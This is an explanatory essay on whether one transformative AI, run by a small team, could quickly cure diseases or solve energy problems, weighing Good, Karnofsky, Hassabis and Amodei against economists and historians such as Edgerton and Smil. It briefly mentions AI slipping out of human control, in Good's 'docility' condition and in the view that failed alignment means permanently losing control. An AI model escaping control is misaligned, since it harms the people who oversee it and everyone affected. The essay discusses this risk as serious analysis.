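# Whether a single transformative AI could solve major problems without long technology development

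## What is claimed, and what the argument assumes

Transformative artificial intelligence is a hypothetical kind of AI whose effect on the world would match that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. New technologies have usually taken decades, and the work of many people, to change ordinary life. But some AI researchers and company heads expect that a single sufficiently capable AI, directed by a small team, would find cures for diseases or cheap sources of energy within a few years, perhaps sooner. Many economists and historians of technology think this is unrealistic, and most of their objections would apply even if such an AI could exist. They argue that a new technology needs more than thinking, such as experiments, equipment, permission and willing customers.

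The dispute is hard to follow because people use the same words for different claims. "Single" may mean one machine or one company, and "solve" may mean finding a method or ending a disease.

### What transformative AI means

Karnofsky (2016) defined "transformative AI" in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the funder Open Philanthropy, which was about to make the risks of AI a priority. His rough definition is AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. His more detailed definition covers any AI that fits at least one of three descriptions. The first is AI that could do everything human scientists would need to do, without human help, to develop another technology that then drives a change on that scale. The second is AI that could do the work behind most of the world's full-time jobs, or behind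 more than half of all wages, at roughly the cost of hiring people. The third is AI that could itself drive the change, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might. The claim about disease and energy rests on the first kind.

Karnofsky wanted "transformative AI" to be a looser term than "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Superintelligence usually means an intellect far beyond humans in virtually every domain, and AGI means a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can. An AI that was superb at forming hypotheses and designing experiments but poor at much else would meet neither definition, yet it could still be transformative. The term's looseness has led to inconsistent use. In *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) found that some writers used it for changes on the scale of electricity and others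 for changes on the scale of the industrial revolution. They proposed "radically transformative" for the larger kind, which is the kind Karnofsky had in mind.

Defining transformative AI by the size of its effect doesn't specify how quickly the effect must come. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, following the economist Robert Ayres, date the first industrial revolution from about 1770 to 1850, so an AI could be transformative in the full sense and still take eighty years to have its effect. The definition also doesn't specify how many people the change would need. To avoid assuming its conclusion, the argument can assume only that the AI can do the thinking that scientists and engineers now do, at least as well, and much faster and more cheaply. The dispute is over whether this ability would quickly lead to solved problems.

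Karnofsky treated the date of such an AI's arrival as a separate question. He thought very high uncertainty was the only defensible position, and put the chance of arrival within twenty years at at least 10%. A wrong forecast of the date would not refute the conditional claim, which concerns what the AI would achieve in its first ten years, whether those years begin in 2030 or 2090. An economist could also accept an early date and still expect the cures to come slowly.

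### From the last invention to "everything else"

The claim predates most of the technology. The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote in a 1959 report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, that a good enough machine could design a better one, after which "all the problems of science and technology will be handed over to machines". Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, was more specific. He expected medicine to make "giant strides every month", and he used explosive development of science to mean development far faster than any before it. He guessed 1978 for the date, and was confident enough that disease would be eliminated to list overpopulation among the resulting problems.

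The best-known statement of the claim is in Good's 1965 *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. He argued that since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Retellings often drop this condition. For example, the passage quoted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* ends just before it.

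Good gives a reason why machine intelligence might grow quickly, but he more or less assumes that it would then solve major problems. That does follow if inventing is an intellectual activity from start to finish. An associate editor of the 1962 volume questioned the assumption in a bracketed note to Good's essay, which said that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress on them. The editor's example was psychical research, which now looks like a poor choice, but the doubt is still reasonable.

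The most quoted modern version of the claim comes from Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2010 and now runs Google DeepMind. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) introduced and published, he recalled the business plan he had pitched to investors: "Step one: Solve intelligence. Step two: Use it to solve everything else." By "everything else" he originally meant medicine and the big questions of science, but he now includes productivity and much more. He said the impact of AGI would probably be ten times that of the industrial revolution and unfold ten times faster, over a decade instead of a century. He added that the economists he talks to are "pretty skeptical".

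He worded his claims about particular problems more carefully. He told the Stanford audience that climate, energy and disease "will be helped by AI". He said that the field had too few demonstrated benefits. His main example of one was AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional structures of proteins, and he thought there should be twenty like it. He said the field had to stop talking about curing cancer hypothetically and cure it.

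People who expect superintelligence often make this claim as part of a broader view about alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the aims its makers intend. As MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) describe it in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, humanity permanently loses control of its future if alignment fails, and people use the AI to solve all their other problems if it succeeds. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject this view, partly because some dangers would arrive before an aligned superintelligence did, and partly because some remedies, such as agreements to share power, have to be in place beforehand. They dispute that the AI would solve all the other problems, but they agree with the optimists that technology could advance quickly, and think a century of progress in ten years is more likely than not.

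### How fast, and how single

The strongest form of the claim is that solutions would come within weeks or months of the AI's arrival. Good's monthly strides in medicine come close to this. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, also comes close, since it describes self-improving machines that quickly leave human intelligence far behind. However, rapid progress in designing machines would not by itself be rapid progress on a problem such as malaria.

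A weaker and more widely argued version of the claim is that AI would compress many decades of progress into five or ten years. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has forecast this for biology. To illustrate such a pace, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925 and the first moon landing in mid-1929. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. Even at that pace, a patient who fell ill at the start might wait several years for a cure.

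The modest form of the claim is that AI speeds up research and raises output as earlier inventions did. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* takes this position and compares AI to the internet. Its baseline is that trend growth in output per person in the world's leading economy has never exceeded three percent a year, even with steam, electricity and computers. An AI of this kind would not be transformative by Karnofsky's standard.

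"Single AI" can also mean several things. It can mean one running system, like the oracle that Good wanted to place under United Nations control, or one trained model running in many copies, like the millions Amodei describes. It can also mean one project, in which an organisation owns the models and computers and decides what they work on. The difference between one system and many copies may not matter much. Good pointed out that if machines communicated closely enough, it would be "a matter of definition" whether there was one or several. The project is the relevant unit for asking whether a small team would be enough.

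Evidence for one of these senses is easily mistaken for evidence of another. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate a century of progress in a decade, but they define AI research effort as the contribution of every AI system active in the world. Their conclusion, even if correct, is therefore little evidence of what one laboratory could do alone. Hassabis's best example, AlphaFold, is evidence against relying on a single project. According to McDowell's transcript, he told his Stanford audience that DeepMind gave AlphaFold's predictions away because it could have explored only a small fraction of their uses on its own. He put the number of researchers now using AlphaFold at about three million.

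### When a problem counts as solved

In this argument, a major problem is one that shortens or impoverishes the lives of very large numbers of people and that better technology could plausibly relieve, such as disease, scarce energy or poverty. It is solved when the harm has largely gone from most of the places it affected, so a promising molecule in a laboratory does not count as a solution.

Economists have standard terms for the steps between the two. Jaffe, Newell and Stavins (2001), in *Technological Change and the Environment*, take them from Joseph Schumpeter, who divided technological change into three stages. Invention is the first development of a new product or process. Innovation is bringing it to market in usable form. Diffusion is its gradual adoption by the firms and people who have a use for it. They note that most inventions never become innovations. In their example, someone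 invents a cleaner hybrid car engine, a manufacturer puts it into cars for sale, and drivers buy them. Even then, pollution falls only if people drive those cars in place of others, and they may drive more because the cars are cheaper to run. The stages also apply to AI. In a legal example from a Jotwell review, a new language model is the invention, a research tool for lawyers is the innovation, and its adoption by law firms is the diffusion.

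The running examples are held up at different stages. Many diseases have no effective treatment, so the missing stage is invention. Hassabis runs Isomorphic Labs, which in Fortune's words "wants to solve all disease with AI", and he hopes to cut drug discovery from years to months. For energy, several working methods already exist, and much of the task is to build them cheaply and in quantity. Poverty depends least on invention. The Gradient cites work by the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, who found that poorer countries used available technologies less intensively, and that such differences in use explain a large part of the differences in countries' incomes during the twentieth century.

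### The five premises

Suppose someone has built the AI and it does what its operators ask, as Good's docility condition requires. The conclusion that a small team could then quickly solve a major problem still depends on five further assumptions.

1. Technology advances slowly mainly because skilled thinking is scarce.
2. Better thinking can shorten or replace most experiments and trials.
3. No other slow task holds back the whole.
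4. One project with few people could hold and direct the necessary capacity.
5. A working invention is most of the way to a solved problem.

MacAskill and Moorhouse nearly assert premise 1. They write that the supply of skilled researchers has historically driven and limited technological progress, with institutions and culture playing some part. They estimate that human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while the AI equivalent grows about 25-fold a year. If a shortage of thinking is what limits progress, that growth in AI effort would remove the limit.

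They are more guarded about premise 2. They grant that experiments need physical labour and equipment, that some depend on the results of others, and that human drug trials are hard to speed up. But they expect AI researchers to get more out of existing data, use simulations in fields where these are good enough, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on choosing the most useful experiments to run.

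The two camps talk past each other most on premise 3. The Gradient describes a hypothetical in which research has two steps, summarising papers and pipetting fluids into test tubes. Even if an AI does the summarising instantly, someone still has to do the pipetting before the next paper can appear. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress is an average across fields, not the pace of the slowest one. A century's worth of progress could happen in a decade with no advance in medicine, provided that mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy subjects moved fast enough. This is right about averages, but it doesn't help anyone who wanted the AI in order to cure disease, because they need progress in medicine.

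Premise 4 conflicts with an old argument of Friedrich Hayek's, repeated in The Gradient, that much of what people know about their work is local and unrecorded, so no single mind can be given all of it. A small team might own the best model in the world and still lack what a hospital pharmacist or a grid engineer knows. Schumpeter's later stages are a problem for premise 5, which is weakest for poverty, where the inventions needed often exist already.

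Weaker forms of the claim require fewer of these premises. A modest speed-up requires little more than a weaker version of premise 1. A century of science in a decade requires the first three, at least for the fields that supply most of the progress, but the work could be spread over a thousand laboratories and the results could go unused for years. Only the full claim, that a few people with one AI could rid the world of a disease soon after switching it on, requires all five.

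## How long new technologies have taken to develop

Sceptics of quick solutions usually begin with history, because useful technologies have rarely arrived within a year or two of the idea behind them. For seven technologies, the table below gives the time from the first demonstration, however crude, that the principle worked to the first practical use by someone outside the laboratory. In Schumpeter's terms, this is the time from invention to innovation. It leaves out diffusion, which often took longer. American factories, for example, took about forty years to switch to electric motors.

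| Technology | First demonstration | First working product | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Chain reaction in Chicago, December 1942 | Bomb tested in July 1945 and used in August | Under 3 |
| Transistor | Bell Labs, December 1947 | Hearing aid, end of 1952 | 5 |
| Aeroplane | Wright brothers' flights, December 1903 | Sale to the US Army, 1909 | 6 |
| Nuclear electricity | Chain reaction in Chicago, December 1942 | Power station at Obninsk, Soviet Union, 1954 | 12 |
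| Jet airliner | Frank Whittle's engine on a test bench, April 1937 | De Havilland Comet in airline service, May 1952 | 15 |
| Rechargeable lithium battery | Stanley Whittingham's cell, 1976 | Sony's lithium-ion battery, 1991 | 15 |
| Fusion power | Hydrogen bomb test, November 1952 | None by late 2026 | 74 so far |

The starting dates are a matter of judgement. The atomic bomb took six and a half years if the count starts with the discovery of fission in December 1938. The sample makes development look faster than it was, because six of its seven technologies succeeded, while many others never left the laboratory.

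Experts can badly misjudge how long a technology will take to develop, as they did with fusion. Physicists had released fusion energy in a bomb by 1952, and it seemed reasonable to expect a fusion power station to follow, since fission was about to make the same move from bombs to power stations. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted controlled fusion within two decades. In December 2022, the National Ignition Facility in California hit a fuel pellet with 2.05 megajoules of laser light and got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy out, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. Fusion fuel has to be hotter than the centre of the sun, and at that temperature it escapes from magnetic fields in ways that researchers often discovered only by building a larger machine. Each large machine takes a decade or more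 to build. The partners in ITER, the biggest of them, signed their agreement in 2006 and do not expect to begin research with it before 2034. Fusion researchers also blame small budgets, with some justification, so technical difficulty is not the only cause of the delay.

### Why the Manhattan Project and Apollo were fast

The US Army took charge of the atomic bomb programme, known as the Manhattan Project, in the summer of 1942 and tested a bomb three years later. The project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $30 billion in today's money, and employed about 125,000 people at its peak. More than 80% of the spending went on the plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State, which made the enriched uranium and the plutonium. Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico where physicists designed the weapon, accounted for about 4%.

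In 1942 nobody knew which way of making enriched uranium or plutonium would work. The Army built plants for three methods of enriching uranium and reactors to make plutonium, and accepted that some of the money would be wasted. An ordinary firm would have tried the most promising method first and waited for the result. The Army in effect paid to avoid serial dependence, in which one step cannot start until the result of an earlier step is known.

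A transformative AI might have sped up only parts of the Manhattan Project. Los Alamos had the design of the uranium bomb ready by about May 1945, but Oak Ridge did not finish enough uranium for it until July, so faster design work would not have made the bomb ready sooner. An AI could have helped more with the plutonium bomb. In 1944 Emilio Segrè measured the first plutonium from a reactor and found that it would set itself off too early in the simple design the laboratory had planned. The designers turned to implosion, in which explosives squeeze a sphere of plutonium inward, and spent about a year on the calculations and trial explosions. An AI might have saved months of that year, though it would have needed the same samples to confirm that the simple design would fail. One could also argue that an AI would have chosen better enrichment plants. The project gave up on the gas centrifuge,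 which later became the standard method of enrichment and uses a small fraction of the electricity that the project's methods needed.

The physicists also had most of the theory before they began, which was unusual. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, but Sadi Carnot did not publish the theory of how efficient a heat engine can be until 1824. In the 126 years between, engineers improved steam engines largely by trial and error.

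Apollo had a similar advantage. President Kennedy set the goal of a moon landing in May 1961, and two astronauts landed in July 1969. The programme cost about $25 billion at the time and employed some 400,000 people at its peak. It needed an enormous amount of engineering but little new science. German engineers had flown a large liquid-fuelled rocket in 1942, and the moon rocket's first-stage engine began as a US Air Force project in the 1950s. The moon landing came 43 years after Robert Goddard launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket in 1926. NASA also saved time by taking a risk. Its engineers had planned to test the stages of the Saturn V rocket over successive flights, but in 1963 George Mueller, the head of the programme, decided to fly all of them together on the first launch. The launch succeeded, so good judgement can remove some serial steps if people accept the risk of losing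 a rocket.

Both projects had a single customer, the US government, which wanted only a few units and would pay almost any price for them, so neither had to make its product cheap or sell it to the public. Nuclear electricity started from the same Chicago experiment as the bomb but took more than four times as long, partly because the bomb project got priority for money and uranium. A remedy for a common disease is more like nuclear electricity than the bomb, because it has to be cheap enough to sell widely. Governments did, however, buy the Covid-19 vaccines on terms similar to wartime ones.

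### More researchers for the same progress

Dated intervals are anecdotes, and anyone can pick others. Economists have tried to measure the difficulty of research more systematically. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, started from a simple equation:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research productivity as growth in something countable, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the yield of a crop, divided by the effective number of researchers. It calculates that number by dividing spending on research by the wage of a highly skilled worker. If growth holds steady while the number of researchers rises, research productivity has fallen.

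Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is computer chips. Since the early 1970s the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, a steady growth rate of about 35% a year. They found that by 2014 the industry needed more than 18 times as many effective researchers to achieve each doubling as it had at the start, so research productivity had fallen 18-fold, or by about 7% a year. They also found declines in research productivity in crop research and medicine. For the American economy as a whole, effective research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while growth had slowed, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every thirteen years. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, take the result as a possible sign that researchers have already found the easy innovations, in which case growth from AI might soon slow.

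The same result can support the opposite conclusion. Chips kept improving for more than forty years because the industry kept adding researchers. If the supply of researchers sets the pace, AI could raise it by adding many more. For a rough calculation, suppose that ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones, rather than simply as time passes. If ideas become twice as hard to find with every thirteen years' worth of progress, a century's worth would make them about 200 times harder to find. Finding them at ten times the present speed would then take roughly 2,000 times the present research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year. At that rate, it would pass the required level within three years of matching human effort.

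The calculation depends, however, on how it measures research effort. Bloom and colleagues counted "effective researchers" by dividing research spending by a wage, so the count includes money spent on clean rooms, trial production lines and test equipment. The 18-fold rise in spending on chip research therefore reflects more machinery as well as more thinking. AI would multiply the thinking, but the two sides disagree about whether it would also multiply the machinery, and the aggregate figures cannot settle the question. The result also depends on measuring growth in percentages. A 35% increase added vastly more transistors to a chip in 2014 than in 1971, and productivity rose if it is measured as transistors added per researcher.

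### What Edgerton and Smil object to

David Edgerton, a historian at King's College London, has spent much of his career arguing that people overrate new inventions and overlook old ones. On 19 December 2017 he gave evidence to a House of Lords committee that was considering public narratives about AI. The Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume* has his testimony at questions 213 to 223. He advised the members to assume, "unless there is evidence to the contrary", that most talk of AI as a fourth industrial revolution was "just reheated nonsense from a hundred years ago". (Computer Weekly's *Fourth industrial revolution AI scepticism rife at Lords committee* printed the milder "reheated rhetoric".)

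Edgerton gave the committee examples of earlier enthusiasm for new technology. In 1948 the American sociologist Harry Elmer Barnes said that atomic energy and supersonic transport were about to bring a fourth industrial revolution. By the 1960s Barnes had decided that the fourth revolution had begun in 1935 and that the world was already in the fifth. Edgerton also read out a 1963 speech in which Harold Wilson, later prime minister, said that computers had powers of memory and judgement far beyond any human being, and that automatic machine tools could now build new machine tools without human help. In Edgerton's view, such enthusiasm had led Britain to invest far too much in atomic energy and supersonic flight, and the country would have been better off without Concorde. He expected any single new technique, including AI, to have a small effect relative to the whole economy.

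The committee asked Edgerton about public trust, jobs and schooling. Nobody asked him what would follow if a machine could do the thinking of scientists and engineers, and he did not address it. His examples are good evidence against trusting people who announce industrial revolutions, but much weaker evidence about what such a machine could do, because the machines Wilson described could not do research and a claim that was false in 1963 can become true later.

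He returned to the subject in a 2026 interview with Bell in *Generative Futures* and was, if anything, harsher. He said AI was "very largely hype" and that the executives who compare it with fire or the Manhattan Project were doing public relations. He asked why they always chose the Manhattan Project and never the programme to build the B-29 bomber, which cost more. He preferred to compare AI with nuclear power, whose promoters had promised electricity too cheap to meter. But he also said that new techniques differ from old ones, so nobody should expect to find "an exact parallel in the past". He meant this as a warning to forecasters, but it also applies to pessimists, because a list of disappointing technologies cannot show that AI will disappoint if the past holds no exact parallel to it.

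The Czech-Canadian energy scholar Vaclav Smil argues in his 2024 essay *Innovation with grains of salt* that the last 150 years brought unprecedented invention, but that the pace has not generally been accelerating. He considers computing the most important exception. Most of the world's electricity still comes from large steam turbines, most new steel from blast furnaces and most cement from rotary kilns, and gas turbines still power intercontinental flights. These technologies have become steadily more efficient, which Smil thinks has mattered more than the celebrated breakthroughs. Even so, he writes that "the world of 2024 is just a version of the world of 1974". He argues that people surrounded by electronics come to expect everything else to improve as quickly.

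Computing has improved far faster than many other technologies. *Technological Stagnation Is a Choice*, American Affairs' review of Smil's 2023 book *Invention and Innovation*, summarises his figures: computing density has risen by about 35% a year for fifty years, while crop yields, energy efficiency, travel speeds and similar measures have improved by 1 to 2% a year. Over fifty years, 1 to 2% a year compounds to an improvement of 1.6 to 2.7 times, and 35% a year to about three million times. (The review's figure of ten billion for microprocessor performance would need nearly 60% a year.) Smil's explanation is that engineers can represent a number on a chip with less and less material, but an aeroplane still has to push air out of the way.

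Bloom and colleagues found that research effort on chips increased 18-fold, so even this exceptional progress became more expensive to sustain. Chip makers could sustain it because each generation of chips sold well enough to pay for research on the next.

The reviewer in American Affairs was at first sympathetic to Smil but ended by rejecting his view, arguing that Smil's own cases of stalled technology stalled for largely political reasons. The *Graf Zeppelin* flew 1.7 million kilometres without injuring anyone, but airships of its kind had no future after newsreels showed the *Hindenburg* burning. Opponents of nuclear power and supersonic airliners used public alarm in much the same way. The reviewer concedes that aeroplanes would eventually have displaced airships anyway, which weakens the example. Smil blames drag, scale and the energy density of fuels, while the reviewer blames regulators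 and frightened publics. Their disagreement matters less to the argument about AI than one might expect, because the first of the five premises requires that technology slowed for lack of clever people, and neither of them thinks it did.

### Whether past cases are a fair comparison

Optimists reply that these intervals can't show how long the work would take if the thinking were nearly instantaneous. Every technology in the table came from human researchers, who take more than twenty years to train, work perhaps fifty hours a week and learn of each other's results months late. The intervals combine the delays of human thinking with every other delay. Optimists therefore consider past technologies the wrong reference class, or set of past cases on which to base a forecast, because AI would be doing the inventing and shouldn't be counted as one more invention.

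The Royal Society's *Science in the Age of AI* (2023), a historical review, also warns against loose comparisons, such as treating AI as the equivalent of the microscope. It recommends the history of digital computing as a better guide, because AI has always depended on the same kind of large digital infrastructure. Electronic computers spread very fast in the United States, from 2 in operation in 1950 to 243 in 1955 and 75,000 in 1970. Yet the economist Robert Gordon, whom the review cites, dates the end of America's rapid gains in living standards to about 1970. Plentiful calculation didn't produce a burst of solved problems. However, those computers could not form a hypothesis or design an experiment, so even this comparison omits the ability in dispute.

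History may also contain more sudden progress than the table suggests. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), the research group AI Impacts examined 37 technological trends and reported ten jumps that each equaled more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. They include the explosive power of the first nuclear weapons and a material discovered in 1987 that conducts electricity without resistance at an unusually high temperature. The group chose many of the trends because someone suspected a jump in them, so the results don't show how common such jumps are in general.

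An informal tally of fifty technologies, from aluminium to wind power, lists a plausible jump in progress for 19 of them, a possible one for 13 and probably none for 18. It rates 12 of the jumps as big, so 24% of the technologies had a big jump at some point by its count. But the tally relies on general histories, and some entries look wrong on closer examination. For example, the MOSFET, the kind of transistor on which modern chips depend, was at first slower and less reliable than its rivals, and the amount of computing that a dollar could buy grew at about the same rate before and after its invention. The 24% also covers each technology's whole history, often centuries, so the chance of a big jump in any particular decade is much lower.

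A jump in a measurement may also not solve any problem. One of AI Impacts' ten jumps is the *Great Eastern*, an 1858 steamship so much larger than any before it that it was more than a hundred years ahead of the trend in ship size. Its owners lost a great deal of money on it.

Aluminium is a better example for the optimists. In 1886 Charles Hall in Ohio and Paul Héroult in France, both in their early twenties, independently found a way to extract the metal with an electric current, and within a few years aluminium went from a luxury to a cheap material. Very small teams with a good idea transformed an industry. But the fact that both men found the same method in the same year suggests that something besides talent had been missing before, probably cheap electricity, since practical generators had come into use only in the previous decade.

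Fisher and Severini doubt that any collection of cases could settle the question. They argue that "transformationalists", who expect AI to remake society, and "skeptics" disagree more about how to interpret history than about machines. Each camp has fitted its own curve to the past. The futurist Ray Kurzweil thinks that each technology follows an S-curve, starting slowly, surging and then levelling off, but that a steeper curve follows it, so that progress as a whole is exponential. His critic Theodore Modis thinks that overall progress is a single S-curve and that we are near its middle. Neither method has a good record. In 1909 the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%, but the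 American figure is now about 92%.

Fisher and Severini distinguish three possible futures by whether bottlenecks or innovations multiply faster. If bottlenecks do, the result is stagnation. If the two keep pace, growth stays steady. If innovations do, each one makes the next easier and progress keeps accelerating. They think which future to expect depends on beliefs that no evidence can fully settle. They place the heavier burden of proof on transformationalists, who have to show that a machine can be intelligent, that the pattern of history will hold over the long term, and that progress will stay exponential.

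That burden fits Kurzweil better than it fits the claim about a single AI, which assumes the intelligent machine from the start. Someone who says that past cases don't apply, because they had only human researchers, is predicting that the pattern will break. This reply is hard to combine with Kurzweil's trend, which depends on the past being a guide. Its defenders only have to show that human thinking caused most of the delay in the past. Historians can investigate that case by case, by asking what the people involved were waiting for.

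The main cause of delay differed a good deal between technologies. The uranium bomb was held up by the time it took to produce enough uranium. Fusion researchers have mostly had to wait for machines to be built, though with a better theory of hot plasmas they might have known which machines to skip. The lithium battery was held up much more by a lack of ideas. Whittingham's cell used metallic lithium, which tended to catch fire. John Goodenough proposed a better material for one electrode in 1980, Akira Yoshino combined it with a safe carbon electrode in 1985, and Sony had a product on sale in 1991. An AI that could have guessed both materials in 1976 might have saved most of the nine years to 1985, but probably not many of the next six, when engineers had to learn to manufacture the battery.

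Public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers exchange secrets over a line that others can hear, comes closest to being a product of thought alone. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the method in 1976 without needing a laboratory, and mathematicians at the British intelligence agency GCHQ had secretly found it a few years earlier. Diffie had believed it was impossible, and kept working partly because he had heard that another researcher, Ralph Merkle, was convinced it could be done. An AI might have found the method decades sooner, but the public had little use for it until the 1990s, when people began to send credit card numbers over the internet.

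## How much faster research goes when thinking is cheap

Premise 1, that technology advances slowly mainly because skilled thinking is scarce, fits public-key cryptography far better than it fits the uranium bomb. Testing it for medicine or energy requires a measure of how much a particular task depends on skilled thinking.

### Returns to intelligence

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay on the good that AI might do, borrows one from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it has run out of planes it gains little from hiring more pilots. An economist would say that the marginal returns to pilots are then low. He proposes asking the same about intelligence, meaning how much it helps with a task to be smarter when everything else stays the same. He lists five things that can keep the returns low:

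- The speed of the outside world. Bacteria and other cells grow at their own pace, so an experiment on them can take days or weeks however clever the experimenter is.
- The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories, but their accelerators have not produced enough data to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity. When three bodies orbit one another, small errors in a forecast of their paths grow exponentially. If the error grows tenfold every month, measurements a thousand times more precise add only three months to the forecast.
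- Constraints from humans. The law requires clinical trials of new drugs, and an AI that respects the law has to wait for them.
- Physical laws. Engineers can fit only so many transistors on a square centimetre of chip before the transistors become unreliable.

He thinks most of these limits would be tight at first and loosen later. For example, an AI might invent a test on cells in a dish that replaces a slower one on live animals. He therefore rejects both the idea that a superior intelligence would solve everything within days and the idea that it would add very little.

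### Amodei's forecast for biology

Amodei measures time from the point when "powerful AI" exists. By this he means a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running in millions of copies that work at 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies have no bodies, but they can order materials, control laboratory robots and tell human technicians what to do. He has in mind a virtual biologist that does the whole job, including choosing the experiments and inventing new instruments. This is his answer to biologists' common objection that AI can analyse data but can't produce better data.

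He estimates that biology gets about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. He guesses that powerful AI could make them at least ten times as often. At ten a year, five to ten years would bring 50 to 100 discoveries, so he forecasts 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in that time. He thinks that could be enough to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease and to reduce cancer deaths by 95% or more.

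The forecast depends on high returns to intelligence for these discoveries, and he gives three reasons to expect them. First, a tiny number of researchers make the discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Second, he argues that many could have come years earlier. His example is CRISPR, a defence bacteria use against viruses, which researchers turned into a gene-editing tool some 25 years after first noticing it. Third, the successful projects were often small and poorly funded, so ingenuity probably mattered more than money.

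Some well-known careers fit his point about repeated success. Karl Deisseroth and Edward Boyden worked together on optogenetics, which uses light to make neurons fire. Deisseroth's laboratory later developed CLARITY, which makes brain tissue transparent, and Boyden's developed expansion microscopy, which swells a sample so that an ordinary microscope can show its details. But a famous discovery also brings a scientist more money, better equipment and stronger students, which make another discovery more likely. The sociologist Robert Merton named this advantage the Matthew effect in 1968. The skill behind repeated success may also not be one that an AI would supply. Frederick Sanger, who won two Nobel Prizes, first for working out the structure of a protein and then for a method of reading DNA, wrote that he preferred doing to thinking or talking and was probably best at it.

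CRISPR is a weaker example than it looks, because the field was short of data for much of its first 25 years. Biologists in Osaka came across the odd repeated sequences in 1987, but nobody knew what they were for. Around 2005, several groups reported that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, which they could see because other researchers had by then put enough virus sequences into public databases. An experiment in 2007 confirmed that the system protects bacteria, and in 2012 Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues showed that it could cut DNA at a chosen place. An AI might have saved part of the last five to seven years, when most of the clues were available. Several journals turned down one of the 2005 papers, and an AI might have recognised the idea's importance sooner than they did.

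The small budgets of successful projects are hard to interpret without knowing how many small projects failed. Suppose funders support 1,000 small projects, each with a 1% chance of a major discovery, and 20 large ones, each with a 10% chance. On average, ten small projects and two large ones will succeed, so most of the successes will be small projects even though each large project was ten times as likely to succeed. Small projects also often depend on expensive ones. Scientists need to know a gene's sequence to edit it, and governments spent roughly $3 billion on the project that first read the human genome.

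Looking only at successes also weakens the other two reasons. People remember the scientists who succeeded twice and forget those who succeeded once or never, and a discovery often seems overdue once someone has made it. The three reasons make it likely that more good researchers would mean more discoveries, but they are poor evidence that the increase would be tenfold.

### What faster thinking does to a project

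A simple formula shows how much faster a project can go. Suppose that thinking takes up a share *f* of the project's time, and everything else, such as experiments and deliveries, takes up the rest. If thinking becomes *k* times faster and nothing else changes, the project takes (1 − *f*) + *f*/*k* of its former time, so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, and use it to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. It gives the following speed-ups for a research project:

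| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Even with AI that thinks a hundred times faster, the top of Amodei's range, a project would have to be about 91% thinking to go ten times faster. Few biology projects involve that much thinking. The formula also overstates the speedup, because it assumes that thinking and waiting never overlap. Biologists do much of their thinking while their cells grow, and speeding up that part saves no time.

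A ten-year biology project might consist of five years of thinking and five years of experiments, with the experiments run in ten rounds of six months each. Making the thinking a hundred times faster would reduce it to 18 days, but the project would still take just over five years. A tenfold speedup would therefore also require the experiments to take less time.

One way to do better is to run more projects at once. If five times as many were under way and each took half as long, ten times as many would finish every year. Laboratories would then need the technicians and equipment to carry out ten times as many experiments a year. A patient waiting for one particular result would still wait five years. The forecast is about total progress, so it could come true even if some diseases still took that long to cure.

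An AI could also choose its experiments better. If it learned as much from two rounds as people now learn from ten, the experiments would take one year and the whole project would go about 9.5 times faster. This divides the term (1 − *f*) in the formula by five. Good judgement about experiments may therefore matter much more than speed. He mentions such judgement only in a footnote, suggesting that AI could learn more from a first round and so narrow the second.

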